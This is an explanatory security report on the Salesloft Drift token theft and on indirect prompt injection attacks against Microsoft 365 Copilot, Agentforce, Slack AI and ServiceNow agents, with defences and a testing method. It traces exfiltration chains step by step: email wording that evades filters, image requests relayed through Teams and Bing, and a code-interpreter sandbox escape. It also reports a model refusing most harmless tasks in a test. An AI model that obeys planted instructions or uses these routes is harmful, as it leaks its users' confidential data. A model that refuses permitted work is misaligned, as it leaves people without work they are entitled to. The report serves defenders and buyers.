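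From 8 to 18 August, the attackers used the tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce databases. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), by Google's investigators, describes how they counted the records of each type and then copied large volumes of them, including support cases. They then searched the copies for passwords and keys to other cloud services, which customers often paste into support tickets when asking for technical help. The attackers deleted their export jobs to hide their activity, but the logs survived.

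On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens for Salesforce, and Salesloft said, incorrectly, that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August Larsen and colleagues reported that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They now advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September, with many of its connections not yet restored.

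Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, Larsen told CyberScoop (*Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*), while Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers". Not all of the 700 necessarily lost data. By early September only 22 companies had publicly confirmed an impact, according to The Hacker News (2025), but that count is surely too low because firms have little reason to volunteer such news. The confirmed cases also vary. Help Net Security lists the software company Elastic among the firms that confirmed data theft, along with Cloudflare, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks, but Elastic's own notice describes an untouched Salesforce database and one email account exposed through Drift Email. Elastic found the exposure through its own investigation, without having been notified that it was affected.

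The attackers stole Drift's tokens from the servers that held them and ran their own program against Salesforce, which accepted the tokens as genuine. They didn't trick Drift's language model, so even perfect resistance to prompt injection would not have stopped them, and the same theft could have happened with a connected app that had no AI in it. Salesforce blamed "a compromise of the app's connection", not a flaw in its own platform. The theft was so large because one vendor held working tokens for hundreds of customers. A Google analyst told CyberScoop that a single token stolen from Salesloft let the attackers reach the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift.

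### Checking the tokens

A customer couldn't have protected Salesloft's GitHub account, but it could have limited what a stolen token was worth. The inventory entry for each connected feature should therefore record its tokens, and the owner should check them:

- Does anyone still use the connection? If not, revoke the token.
- What can it read? A chatbot that records sales leads may have no need for support cases.
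- Where can it connect from? Genuine Drift traffic came from a known set of internet addresses, and Salesloft told customers to treat any other source as suspect.
- How long does it last? Larsen and colleagues recommend session timeouts, which shorten the useful life of a stolen session.
- What secrets are in the data it can read? Staff should remove passwords and keys from old tickets, and replace any that still work.

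Restricting which IP addresses can connect would have blocked much of the activity Google recorded, including connections through Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. It wouldn't stop an attacker working from the vendor's servers, and these attackers had been inside Drift's. So the firm also needs an alert for unusual behaviour, such as a sudden bulk export or a deleted export job.

The alarm has to trigger a response quickly. *Unpacking the Salesloft Incident* (Foulger, 2026) describes an attack on a customer of the security company Darktrace that went from the first suspicious login to the deletion request in less than a minute. Darktrace's software proposed disabling the account, but the customer's settings required human approval first. Suspending a chatbot's connection is easy to undo, and at worst the firm loses a few sales leads, so software should be able to do it without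 human approval.

The firm should also practise revoking access before it has to. Salesloft could cancel the tokens it managed centrally, but some customers had connected Drift to other companies' products with API keys, which are long-lived passwords for programs. Those customers had to revoke each key themselves in each product.

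## How text from outsiders can take control of an assistant

The attackers who stole data from Drift's customers used stolen access tokens and did not manipulate the language model. EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, required no stolen token or password. An outsider only had to email an employee and wait for the employee to ask Copilot an ordinary question.

Researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, had a working version of the attack in January 2025 and told Microsoft privately. Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on its own servers in May, and Aim Labs published its findings in June. Adir Gruss, Aim Security's co-founder, told Fortune that his team had spent about three months working out how Copilot works internally. They needed to know this to get past several defences Microsoft had built.

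### EchoLeak, one control at a time

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim Labs' report. It starts with an email that contains no malware, only text that reads like routine business correspondence, so ordinary mail security is unlikely to stop it. Suppose it reaches the sales manager who asked Copilot about a contract renewal. The next time she asks about a project, retrieval finds the email and places it in the model's input beside the firm's internal documents. The permission check passes because the email is in her own mailbox. Nothing at this stage separated outsiders' text from internal material.

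Microsoft's input filter used a classifier, a program trained to sort text into categories, to detect and block instructions aimed at Copilot. It would have caught a crude command, but the researchers worded their email as a request to the human recipient, and the classifier let it through. This kind of mistake is hard to avoid because business email is full of requests, and a request to a colleague can look exactly like an instruction to an assistant.

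The model then followed the email's instructions and put sensitive material from its input into the answer. The manager's permissions didn't prevent this, because Copilot was acting as a confused deputy. Aim Labs called the attack an "LLM scope violation", meaning text from outside the firm had steered how the model used the firm's internal data. The email's instructions also kept it out of the answer's sources, so the manager had no sign that a stranger's message was involved.

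The attacker still needed a way to get the data out. Copilot couldn't send email by itself, but it could write a web address with the data inside it. Microsoft had foreseen this and removed outside links from Copilot's answers. Those answers are written in Markdown, a simple formatting code. The filter worked on the usual form of Markdown link, but not on a less common form that gives the address separately from the link's text. To exploit that gap alone, the attacker would have needed the manager to click the link.

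An automatically loaded image removed the need for a click. But Microsoft's content security policy, which lists the sites a page may load material from, didn't include the attacker's server, so the browser blocked the connection.

The researchers got round the list by using a Microsoft Teams service that was on it. The service creates previews by fetching whatever web address it receives. The browser sent its image request to Teams, which the policy allowed, and Teams passed the request to the attacker's server with the confidential data still in the address. A content security policy governs only the browser's requests, so it could not block what the Microsoft server fetched afterwards. At most, the manager would have seen what looked like a broken image.

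Reddy and Gujral call this "a complete failure of the AI system's isolation mechanisms". That seems too strong, since the content security policy blocked the direct route and the researchers had to find an indirect one. But the three controls failed for unrelated reasons, so fixing one would not have fixed the other two. The classifier misclassified some wording, the link filter recognized only some of the ways to write a link, and the policy allowed requests to a service that would fetch anything.

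### SearchLeak and a link to Microsoft's own site

A year later, *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) described another way to get data out of Copilot. Taler, who works for the security company Varonis, targeted Copilot's Enterprise Search, which searches a firm's emails, meetings and files.

Like many search pages, this one could take its query from the web address, so a link could open it with the search already filled in. Copilot treated the text in the link as both search terms and instructions. An attacker could therefore write instructions into a link and send it by email or chat, and the victim had to click it once. The link led to a genuine Microsoft site, which gave phishing filters no basis for blocking it.

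SearchLeak's entry point is awkward for a defender because the attacker's text arrived in the place reserved for the user's own request. A filter that inspected only retrieved emails and documents would have missed it. EchoLeak used an email, which software can at least label as coming from outside.

The next failure was a race condition, meaning that the result depended on which of two steps happened first. Microsoft's software made any image code in an answer harmless by turning it into plain text, but only after Copilot had finished writing. Copilot shows its answers as it writes them, so the browser had already fetched the image by then.

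The content security policy again stopped the browser from contacting an unknown server. The attack got around this through another trusted Microsoft service, Bing, whose search-by-image feature fetches a picture from any address it receives.

In Taler's worked example, the attacker obtains the title of one email. Even a title can be sensitive, because many services put login codes in the subject line. Taler also lists salary data, acquisition plans and meeting notes among the material at risk. That is a fair inference from the data Copilot can access, but it goes beyond what the example shows.

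According to Taler, the attack needed all three weaknesses. Two of them, the race condition and the detour through Bing, are types of web flaw that security testers have known about for a decade or more. The language model provided the third, a way for a stranger to place image code in a page that only the victim could open. Taler had used the same kind of link against the consumer version of Copilot, in an attack called Reprompt that Microsoft patched in January 2026, according to The Next Web. He was surprised that it still worked in the business version, which is supposed to have extra protection.

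### ReLeak's three exits

On 3 December 2026, Cato AI Labs disclosed three more attacks on Copilot in *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026). Cato AI Labs is the Aim Labs team, renamed after Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025. All three attacks begin as EchoLeak did, with an email that the victim doesn't need to open, but they differ in how they extract the data.

One attack sends the data through Bing using an image. In another, the attacker's email causes Copilot to save a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF document containing a link with confidential data in it. Microsoft's background processing of stored files then contacts the link's address. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, reports that in tests the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the document.

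The remaining attack uses Copilot's code interpreter, which writes and runs small programs to answer questions about data. These programs run in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that should have no network connection. The researchers broke that isolation and had a program send the data straight to an outside server. Antipov notes that Microsoft promised in its documentation that no traffic could enter or leave such sandboxes, so even customers who read it carefully would have been misled.

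| Attack | Entry | Data reached | Exit | Failed control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchLeak | Link to Microsoft's site; one click | An email title in the example; potentially anything the user may open | Image request relayed by Bing | Search box accepted instructions; image protection came too late; policy trusted Bing |
| ReLeak, images | Unopened email | Confidential data the user may open | Image request relayed by Bing | Injection filter; trust in Bing |
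| ReLeak, files | Unopened email | Confidential data the user may open | Link in a generated file, fetched by Microsoft's servers | Injection filter; background processing contacted an outside address |
| ReLeak, code | Unopened email | Confidential data the user may open | Direct connection from the code interpreter | Injection filter; sandbox isolation |

Microsoft fixed the code flaw in September 2026 and the other two in November, according to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026). Customers did not need to install anything.

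### What came back after the first repair

Reddy and Gujral report that after EchoLeak, Microsoft began stripping embedded images and the less common kind of link from content coming in from outside. This change closes the route the researchers had used, but it couldn't have stopped SearchLeak, whose text came in through a link to the search page. The ReLeak emails still got past Microsoft's injection filter more than a year later.

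Later attacks also used a trusted service as a relay. EchoLeak went through Teams, while SearchLeak and one ReLeak attack went through Bing. Varonis published SearchLeak on 15 June 2026, after Microsoft had fixed it, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes*. Cato reported the ReLeak flaws to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August, and Microsoft didn't close the Bing route until 15 November. Antipov describes the two Bing channels as similar but doesn't say that they used the same Bing feature. Either way, the earlier fix seems to have blocked one path to Bing without solving the general problem that a trusted service will contact outside addresses.

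The file and code exits differ because they depend on things Copilot can do besides answering. Faisal points out that each new ability became another way for data to leave. These exits are also harder for a customer to monitor. When Microsoft's servers fetch a link from a stored file, the request never crosses the customer's network, and closing the chat window doesn't prevent it.

*Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026), published in August by the security company Rubrik, describes another attack on the code interpreter. It starts when a user asks Copilot about a malicious document, which opens a live channel into the user's chat session. The attacker can then send prompts, read Copilot's replies and decide what to ask next. An attacker using ChatMate could therefore begin by asking what the victim's files contain, whereas in attacks like EchoLeak the attacker has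 to decide in advance what to ask for, without knowing what is in them.

A buyer can't tell from the number of these disclosures whether Copilot became less safe between 2025 and 2026, or whether it is less safe than its competitors, because more searching turns up more flaws. Copilot is an obvious target for researchers who want attention, and Cato, Varonis and Rubrik all sell security products. Searching has probably become easier as well. Antipov reports that Cato's researchers directed AI agents that wrote test cases, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt.

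The recurrence supports what Aim's researchers told Fortune in 2025, that EchoLeak came from a design flaw in agents built on language models rather than an ordinary bug. If the cause had been a faulty link filter, a better one would have fixed the problem. Cato says "too little progress has been made" in the year and a half since.

### The same weakness at other vendors

In September 2025 Noma Security published ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce, a product for building agents that work with customer records. Many firms' websites have a form where visitors leave their details, and Salesforce stores each entry as a sales lead. Noma's researchers put hostile instructions in the form's description field. When an employee later asked the agent about that lead, the agent followed the instructions, collecting data about other leads and placing it in an image address.

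Salesforce's list of trusted sites also failed, but in a different way. One domain on it had expired, and Noma bought it for about five dollars. Salesforce took the domain back and began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for its agents' output. The lesson for anyone who runs such a list is to check who owns each entry as well as what the service behind it will do.

Slack AI, which answers questions from a company's chat messages, had a comparable flaw in 2024. The security company PromptArmor showed that someone with an account in the company's workspace, perhaps a contractor, could post instructions in a public channel that nobody else had joined. If a colleague then asked Slack AI about a password-like key stored in a private channel, the instructions could make it answer with a link that had the key hidden in its address. Clicking the link would send the key to the attacker. Slack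 first replied that it intended all members to be able to search public channels. It later issued a patch and said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

Both replies were accurate but incomplete. The attacker never gained permission to read the private channel. Slack AI, another confused deputy, used the victim's permission instead.

ServiceNow's software handles support requests inside large companies. In November 2025 the security company AppOmni reported that ServiceNow's AI agents could, by default, find one another and pass work along. Text that a junior user left in a record could cause a harmless agent, running on behalf of a senior user, to have a more powerful agent change records or copy data. ServiceNow said the agents were behaving as intended and clarified its documentation, so customers who consider this behaviour dangerous have to change the settings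 themselves.

Google does not promise a permanent fix for indirect prompt injection. Gavish (2026), writing for the company's security team in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says it is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on".

### Demonstrations and actual harm

The attacks described so far were all demonstrations. The subtitle of Reddy and Gujral's paper calls EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, which is true in the sense that the product was in use. But researchers carried out the attack, and the paper reports no evidence that criminals used it. Cato likewise says it knows of no customer who lost data through ReLeak.

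Microsoft's assurance about EchoLeak carries more weight than Cato's because Microsoft runs the servers that relayed the data and could look for traces. Cato can't search Microsoft's logs, so its statement means little more than that nobody has told it of a victim. Victims might not know, because the attack hid its source, showed at most a broken image, and sent the data out through Microsoft's own servers.

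In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in a theft that involved a company AI tool. The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Futurism's account of Binance's investigation, the thieves prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool. Security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the tool, one of Binance's own, was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

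So the AI tool was one step among several in that theft. The sum stolen doesn't show how much hijacking an assistant is worth to a criminal, because it also reflects months of other work and the unusual amount of money within reach. It is also unclear what "hijacked" means here. The thieves might have fed the tool hostile text, or they might have logged in with stolen credentials, as the Drift attackers did. The two methods call for different defences. It would be a mistake to cite Binance as proof that prompt injection causes billion-dollar losses.

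The cases show that these flaws exist in widely used products and return after repairs. Readers can't estimate from them how likely a typical firm is to suffer such an attack, because the cases are all successful demonstrations and don't show how many firms attackers tried or how many attempts failed.

### Counting hostile text on the web

The public web is one place where researchers can count prompt injections. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. Their sample covered 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). Because articles explaining prompt injection contain the same phrases, they reviewed the 27,860 matches and found that 12,075 were genuine prompt injections.

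Those 12,075 injections were on 9,676 pages, about eight in every million, and 285 hosts, about one in every 87,000. The study's total of 15,387 also includes injections found through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. The researchers searched them specifically for suspicious phrases, so the extra cases help to describe injections but can't show how common they are.

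The true number is higher, because a phrase search misses disguised wording, most other languages and text inside images. Common Crawl also contains few pages that require a login and no private mailboxes.

Of the 15,387 injections, 8,894 were meant to disrupt the AI reading the page, often by making it produce nonsense, and only 13 were meant to extract data. There were also 4,093 meant to stop AI from reusing personal or copyrighted material and 3,096 meant to expose automated visitors. (One injection can fall into several categories.) In the Common Crawl sample, site operators had placed four in five of the injections, which suggests that many were there to protect pages from scrapers. A firm whose assistant browses the web may run into these defences even if nobody has targeted it.

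Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether the injections work. They asked 13 models to summarise 100 pages, each with the injection they had found on it. Each model saw every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials.

| Models | Trials | Times the model obeyed the injection | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, open | 1,200 | 50 | 4.2% |
| Medium, open | 2,000 | 12 | 0.6% |
| Large, open | 1,200 | 14 | 1.2% |
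| Closed | 800 | 5 | 0.6% |

Overall, the models obeyed in 81 trials, or 1.6%. They obeyed more often when software had reduced the page to plain text (3.9% across all models and 8% for the small ones) than when they received its full HTML code (1.1%). The researchers attribute the difference to the way site owners usually hide these instructions, for example in tiny or invisible lettering. The HTML shows that the text is hidden, but in plain text the instruction looks like any other sentence.

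They also warn that the rates for the longer formats are low partly because some models failed on long pages and produced no usable answer. About 20% of the HTML trials failed, but leaving them out raises the rate only from 1.1% to roughly 1.4%, still far below the rate for plain text. More worryingly, in six trials the model pointed out the injection and obeyed it anyway, so an assistant that warns its user about a hostile page may already have followed the page's instructions.

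None of this measures how an assistant would fare against a skilled attacker. The injections on these pages were fixed text, mostly written for scrapers in general, whereas the EchoLeak researchers spent months studying one product. The trials also did not test agents that can act. A success rate of 0.6% for closed models does not contradict OpenAI's finding that one carefully built attack on ChatGPT worked half the time.

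Google (2026) also searched Common Crawl and, like Khodayari and colleagues, found that most matches were harmless text about prompt injection. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* quotes its main result, that the number of malicious injections Google found in the archive rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. This figure does not directly measure attacks on companies, and it excludes social media, which Google left for a separate study.

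The 32% rise could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200, because, as Khodayari and colleagues point out, Google gives no estimate of how common injections are. Having data from only the start and end of a three-month period also makes it hard to distinguish a trend from a few sites adding the same text to many pages. Khodayari and colleagues found that this kind of copying is normal, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of the injections they found.

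According to Help Net Security, researchers at the security company Forcepoint see shared templates as a sign of organised tooling, but neither they nor Google found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Attackers copying from a blog post would produce the same pattern. Google saw few advanced attacks of the kind security researchers published in 2025, and concluded that attackers "have yet not productionized this research at scale" (SecurityWeek). It expects attacks to become more numerous and more sophisticated.

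The two rates from Khodayari and colleagues don't measure the risk of a targeted attack. Multiplying them (eight pages in a million times 1.6%) gives about one obeyed injection for every eight million pages read. But an attacker who wants a particular firm's contracts will email the firm, as the EchoLeak and ReLeak researchers did, rather than leave a trap on a random web page, and can send a second email if the first one fails. To estimate that risk, someone would need to count the hostile emails that reach firms with assistants and the share that succeed. The vendors are best placed to do this, since their filters and servers handle the messages.

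## Choosing and testing defences against hostile text

Without those counts, a firm cannot know how often attackers will test the defences it chooses. Some defences try to recognise hostile text and either keep it from reaching the model or stop the model from following its instructions. Others limit what can happen when the model follows those instructions anyway. The customer controls only a few of these defences.

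| Defence | Who applies it | Cost in usefulness | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to resist | Model supplier | The model may refuse harmless work | Wording unlike the training examples |
| Marking outside text | Vendor or agent builder | Heavy marking can make the text harder to use | The model obeys marked text anyway |
| Filtering input | Vendor; some filters need a customer licence | Some genuine messages disappear | Attacks that read like normal business |
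| Excluding external email | Customer | No help with email from customers or suppliers | Hostile text in files, web pages and links |
| Blocking outside images and links | Mostly the vendor | Answers lose some pictures and links | An exit nobody thought of |
| Separating reading from acting | Vendor or agent builder | More tasks fail | False data |
| Confirming actions | Vendor, sometimes with customer settings | Interruptions | Tired users; leaks that involve no visible action |

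### The case for planning on failure

In December 2025 David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that "there's a good chance prompt injection will never be properly mitigated". Detecting attacks, training models and marking outside text are meant to make a model separate instructions from data, which it has no built-in way to do. He thinks these measures are worth using because they reduce the risk, but he tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

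He puts more trust in safeguards outside the language model. One simple rule, from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. An assistant that had just read a stranger's email could then do only what the firm would let the stranger do. This would be very safe, but if applied strictly, it would stop the sales manager's assistant from comparing a customer's email with the firm's own contract, which is the kind of work she wants it for.

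*How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences, but says that detecting prompt injection deterministically is an unsolved research problem. It therefore uses classifiers and marks untrusted text to reduce the number of successful injections, and uses permissions, blocked routes for data exfiltration and user consent to limit the harm from those that still succeed.

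Willison (2025) rejects the argument that a defence which works 99% of the time is still worthwhile. Parameterised queries stop SQL injection completely when programmers apply them correctly, and he argues that nothing built on a database would be safe if they worked only 99% of the time. That seems right for a defence used alone, but a 99% filter used alongside other defences still forces an attacker to make more attempts, some of which the firm may notice.

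Two defences together can protect less than their separate failure rates suggest. If a filter misses one hostile message in ten and the model follows the instructions in one in ten, only one in a hundred gets past both, provided the two fail for unrelated reasons. An email worded like ordinary correspondence, as EchoLeak's was, may well be harder for both to recognise.

### Training, marking and filtering

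Model suppliers can train a model to give instructions found in outside text less weight than the user's. Some models resist such instructions much better than others. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3.2%. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

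These rates don't predict what would happen to an office assistant, because the competitors could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to aim for, most of the models ran with their reasoning mode off, and newer models have since replaced many of them. But a seventeenfold difference between models under the same rules is a good reason to ask which model a feature uses. A more capable model may not be more resistant, because capability and resistance were only weakly related.

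Caution can also make a model less useful. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks in a test environment built around prompt injection. They suspect that the model reacted to signs of the test, in which case it would refuse fewer tasks in an office.

Marking changes the input to set outside text apart. Microsoft's version, Spotlighting, puts a random delimiter around the outside text, inserts a special character between its words, or encodes all of it, and tells the model not to follow any instructions it contains. The model still has to interpret the marked text to summarise it, so the defence depends on the model following that instruction.

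A filter doesn't need that cooperation, because a separate classifier examines the text first. Microsoft has begun doing this before email reaches the mailbox. According to Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026), Defender quarantines messages it identifies as prompt injection, as it does with phishing. The feature is on by default for customers with Defender's Plan 2, which comes with Microsoft's more expensive E5 licences. Shared mailboxes, such as a sales team's, are easy to miss, but each one that receives outside email needs this protection too, because Copilot can read any shared mailbox its user has access to.

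All three methods do worse against attackers who adapt. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences, including Spotlighting. Dziemian and colleagues add that such attacks can easily defeat defences whose own tests had reported no successful attacks. Filters should do better against the copied templates that Khodayari and colleagues found all over the web, since a classifier can learn them. Filters are cheap protection against unskilled attackers but are unlikely to offer buyers much more.

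### Keeping email out and data in

The bluntest limit available to a Microsoft customer is to keep outside email away from Copilot altogether. A data-loss prevention rule, off by default, leaves messages from external senders in the inbox but stops Copilot from finding or summarising them. Office 365 IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) points out that the rule also covers messages received before the firm switched it on, so Copilot can give a different answer to the same question afterwards.

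This rule would probably have stopped EchoLeak but not SearchLeak, where the hostile text arrived in a link. The rule is still in preview. In a notice updated on 6 November, Microsoft (2026) moved the start of general release from January to June 2027.

The rule severely limits Copilot's usefulness to a sales team, because most of what the team wants summarised comes from outside. Office 365 IT Pros suggests applying the rule only to likely targets, such as executives, through an administrative unit (a named group of accounts). An older Microsoft page says that rules for Copilot don't support such units, so a firm should check that the restriction works. The rule also treats mail from a sister company as external if that company has its own Microsoft 365 system, even if the two systems are linked.

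Blocking outside images and links has much smaller drawbacks, but customers mostly depend on the vendor to do it. In July 2025, Microsoft described its blocks as deterministic and said that it looks for variants of an attack after each report. SearchLeak and ReLeak came later. A deterministic block is reliable only for the route it covers, so attackers look for other routes.

User confirmation covers actions such as sending email. Microsoft says Copilot requires a user to initiate or approve actions that could change content or send it out. But Microsoft's *Information-flow control* says that human approval "scales poorly, erodes vigilance" and takes away the autonomy that makes agents useful. Approval also does not stop an image from loading automatically.

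### Separating the reader from the actor

A more ambitious design splits an agent so that the part that reads outside text can't decide what the agent does. The best-known example is CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. Suppose the sales manager asks an agent to find the renewal date in a customer's latest email and send it to her director.

1. A planning model sees only her request and writes a short program: fetch the email, extract the date, send it to the director.
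2. An ordinary piece of software, the interpreter, runs the program. It passes the email to a second model, which can extract the date but can't use any tools.
3. The interpreter stores the date without showing it to the planning model. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), it also records where each value came from and who may read it.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks those records against the firm's rules, and allows or refuses the step.

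A hostile instruction in the email can't add a step to the program, because the planning model wrote the program without access to the email. The instruction can still make the second model return the wrong date. A rule could block any payment to an account number taken from an email, but no rule of this kind can detect a false renewal date.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on teams of agents that pass work to one another, using 949 attack cases for each model. They also tested their own successor to it, multi-CaMeL. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

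| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The few attacks that beat CaMeL all succeeded when one agent passed work to another. The first agent copied outside text into its message, and the second treated the whole message as its user's request. Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and outside data separately, and its interpreter prevents them from being mixed. A firm buying a multi-agent product should ask what happens to outside text when agents pass work to each other.

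CaMeL makes agents noticeably less useful. On AssetOpsBench, a separate set of professional tasks, it lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, or 0.85 for the strongest two. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) was more favourable, describing the original CaMeL as having "comparable task performance" on an earlier benchmark. Much of the difficulty arises because the planner has to write the steps without seeing the content they depend on. If the manager asks an agent to deal with the requests in her inbox, the planner can't write the steps, because they are in the emails it isn't allowed to read.

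These results alone give no reason to add CaMeL to GPT-5.5, because it reduces usefulness without improving measured security. But the benchmark's attacks were fixed in advance, and the researchers warn that GPT-5.5's score of zero may reflect the choice of attacks rather than immunity. CaMeL's advantage is that no wording in the email can add a step to the plan. This still depends on a correct interpreter and sensible rules, and *CapLite* (2026) cites an argument that nobody has properly tested defences outside the model against adaptive attackers.

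The design suits some agents better than others. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to agents that operate a computer through its screen, and these kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. A misleading screen could still lead the agent to follow a harmful branch already in its plan.

Microsoft's equivalent, FIDES, labels data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. Microsoft gives the example of Alex, who asks an agent to answer his email. Priya has sent him early sales figures, and Marco, who isn't entitled to see them, has written to ask about them. Only Alex and Priya may read the first email, and only Alex and Marco the second. A reply based on both may go only to people who could read both, so

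{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex},

and the software won't send it to Marco without asking. No attacker is involved here, so the labels also prevent an ordinary mistake.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) report in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that FIDES stopped every attack in the benchmark when suitable rules were on. With the rules off, attacks got through, and the extra machinery alone reduced usefulness by 6.3%. Customers can't add FIDES to Copilot themselves, but firms that build their own agents can get it in Microsoft's Agent Framework, where it was still experimental in May 2026. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) warns that the software trusts data from any tool the developer forgot to label, whereas a safety feature should distrust unlabelled data by default.

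### An acceptance test

Before giving an assistant to staff, a firm can test it without using real secrets or a real exploit. The tester sets up an account with an ordinary employee's permissions and gives it documents about an invented project, each with its own made-up code. If a code turns up outside the firm, the tester can tell which document and trial it came from.

The test should use the real product with its real connections to mail, files and customer records. Testing the same model in a chat window would skip the retrieval, filters and link handling that EchoLeak and ReLeak depended on. The tester then sends messages from an outside address to try to get the assistant to do something harmless and easy to recognise, such as repeating a code. A specialist can supply these messages. The vendor's rules on security testing apply.

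Every outward channel needs its own trials:

- images and links in answers
- files that the assistant creates
- programs that it runs
- emails and chat messages
- connected applications, and any record that an outsider can see

The tester has to watch the test address for incoming data, because a compromised assistant may give a normal answer. In one ReLeak attack the data left up to eight minutes after the conversation ended, so it makes sense to keep watching for an hour. The tester should also request the test address by hand and check that the visit appears in the log, because otherwise 300 clean results may only mean that the logging was off.

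For each trial, the tester should record whether the message reached the model, whether the model obeyed it, and whether any data left the system. If the model obeys 20 times in 300 and nothing gets out, only the blocked exits are preventing a leak, and a new exit could cause one. A customer can't always see the first two results but can ask the vendor for them. The tester should also run some everyday tasks, since a defence that blocks customers' genuine emails will soon be switched off.

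A passed test is valid only until the product changes. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) dates Microsoft's three repairs to 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, so a test in October could have found one flaw fixed and two still open. The firm should repeat the test after each vendor update, new model or new connection, and also on a schedule, because vendors don't announce every change. The competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe also recurs, and its organisers had run it six times by August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

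### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose the firm runs 300 trials and nothing gets out. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the test gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% per attempt. (A handy approximation is 3 divided by the number of trials.)

An upper bound of 1% sounds reassuring until somebody tries repeatedly. At 1%, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability

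1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

| Trials with no success | Upper bound per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 5,840 | 0.05% | 5% |

The 63% is the worst case consistent with the test results. The true rate could be far lower, but 300 trials are too few to establish that. Getting the last column down to 5% takes nearly 6,000 clean trials. Most customers won't run that many, but a vendor could easily automate them.

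The trials also have to be independent, and repeats of the same message usually aren't. If the tester sends 30 different messages ten times each, and the result depends almost entirely on the wording, the test amounts to about 30 independent trials, not 300. The bound is then closer to 9.5%.

More trials of the same kind can't solve the problem of an adaptive attacker. The 1% applies only to messages drawn from the same mix as the tester's. An adaptive attacker drops what fails, keeps what nearly works, and may arrive at a message far more effective than anything in the test, as with the attack on ChatGPT that worked half the time.

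An attacker can also buy a Copilot licence and practise on a private account, in which case the victim may see only the finished attack. David C advises firms to watch for failed actions, because an attacker will probably have to refine the attack and the failures may give him away. This monitoring would miss failures on the attacker's own account.

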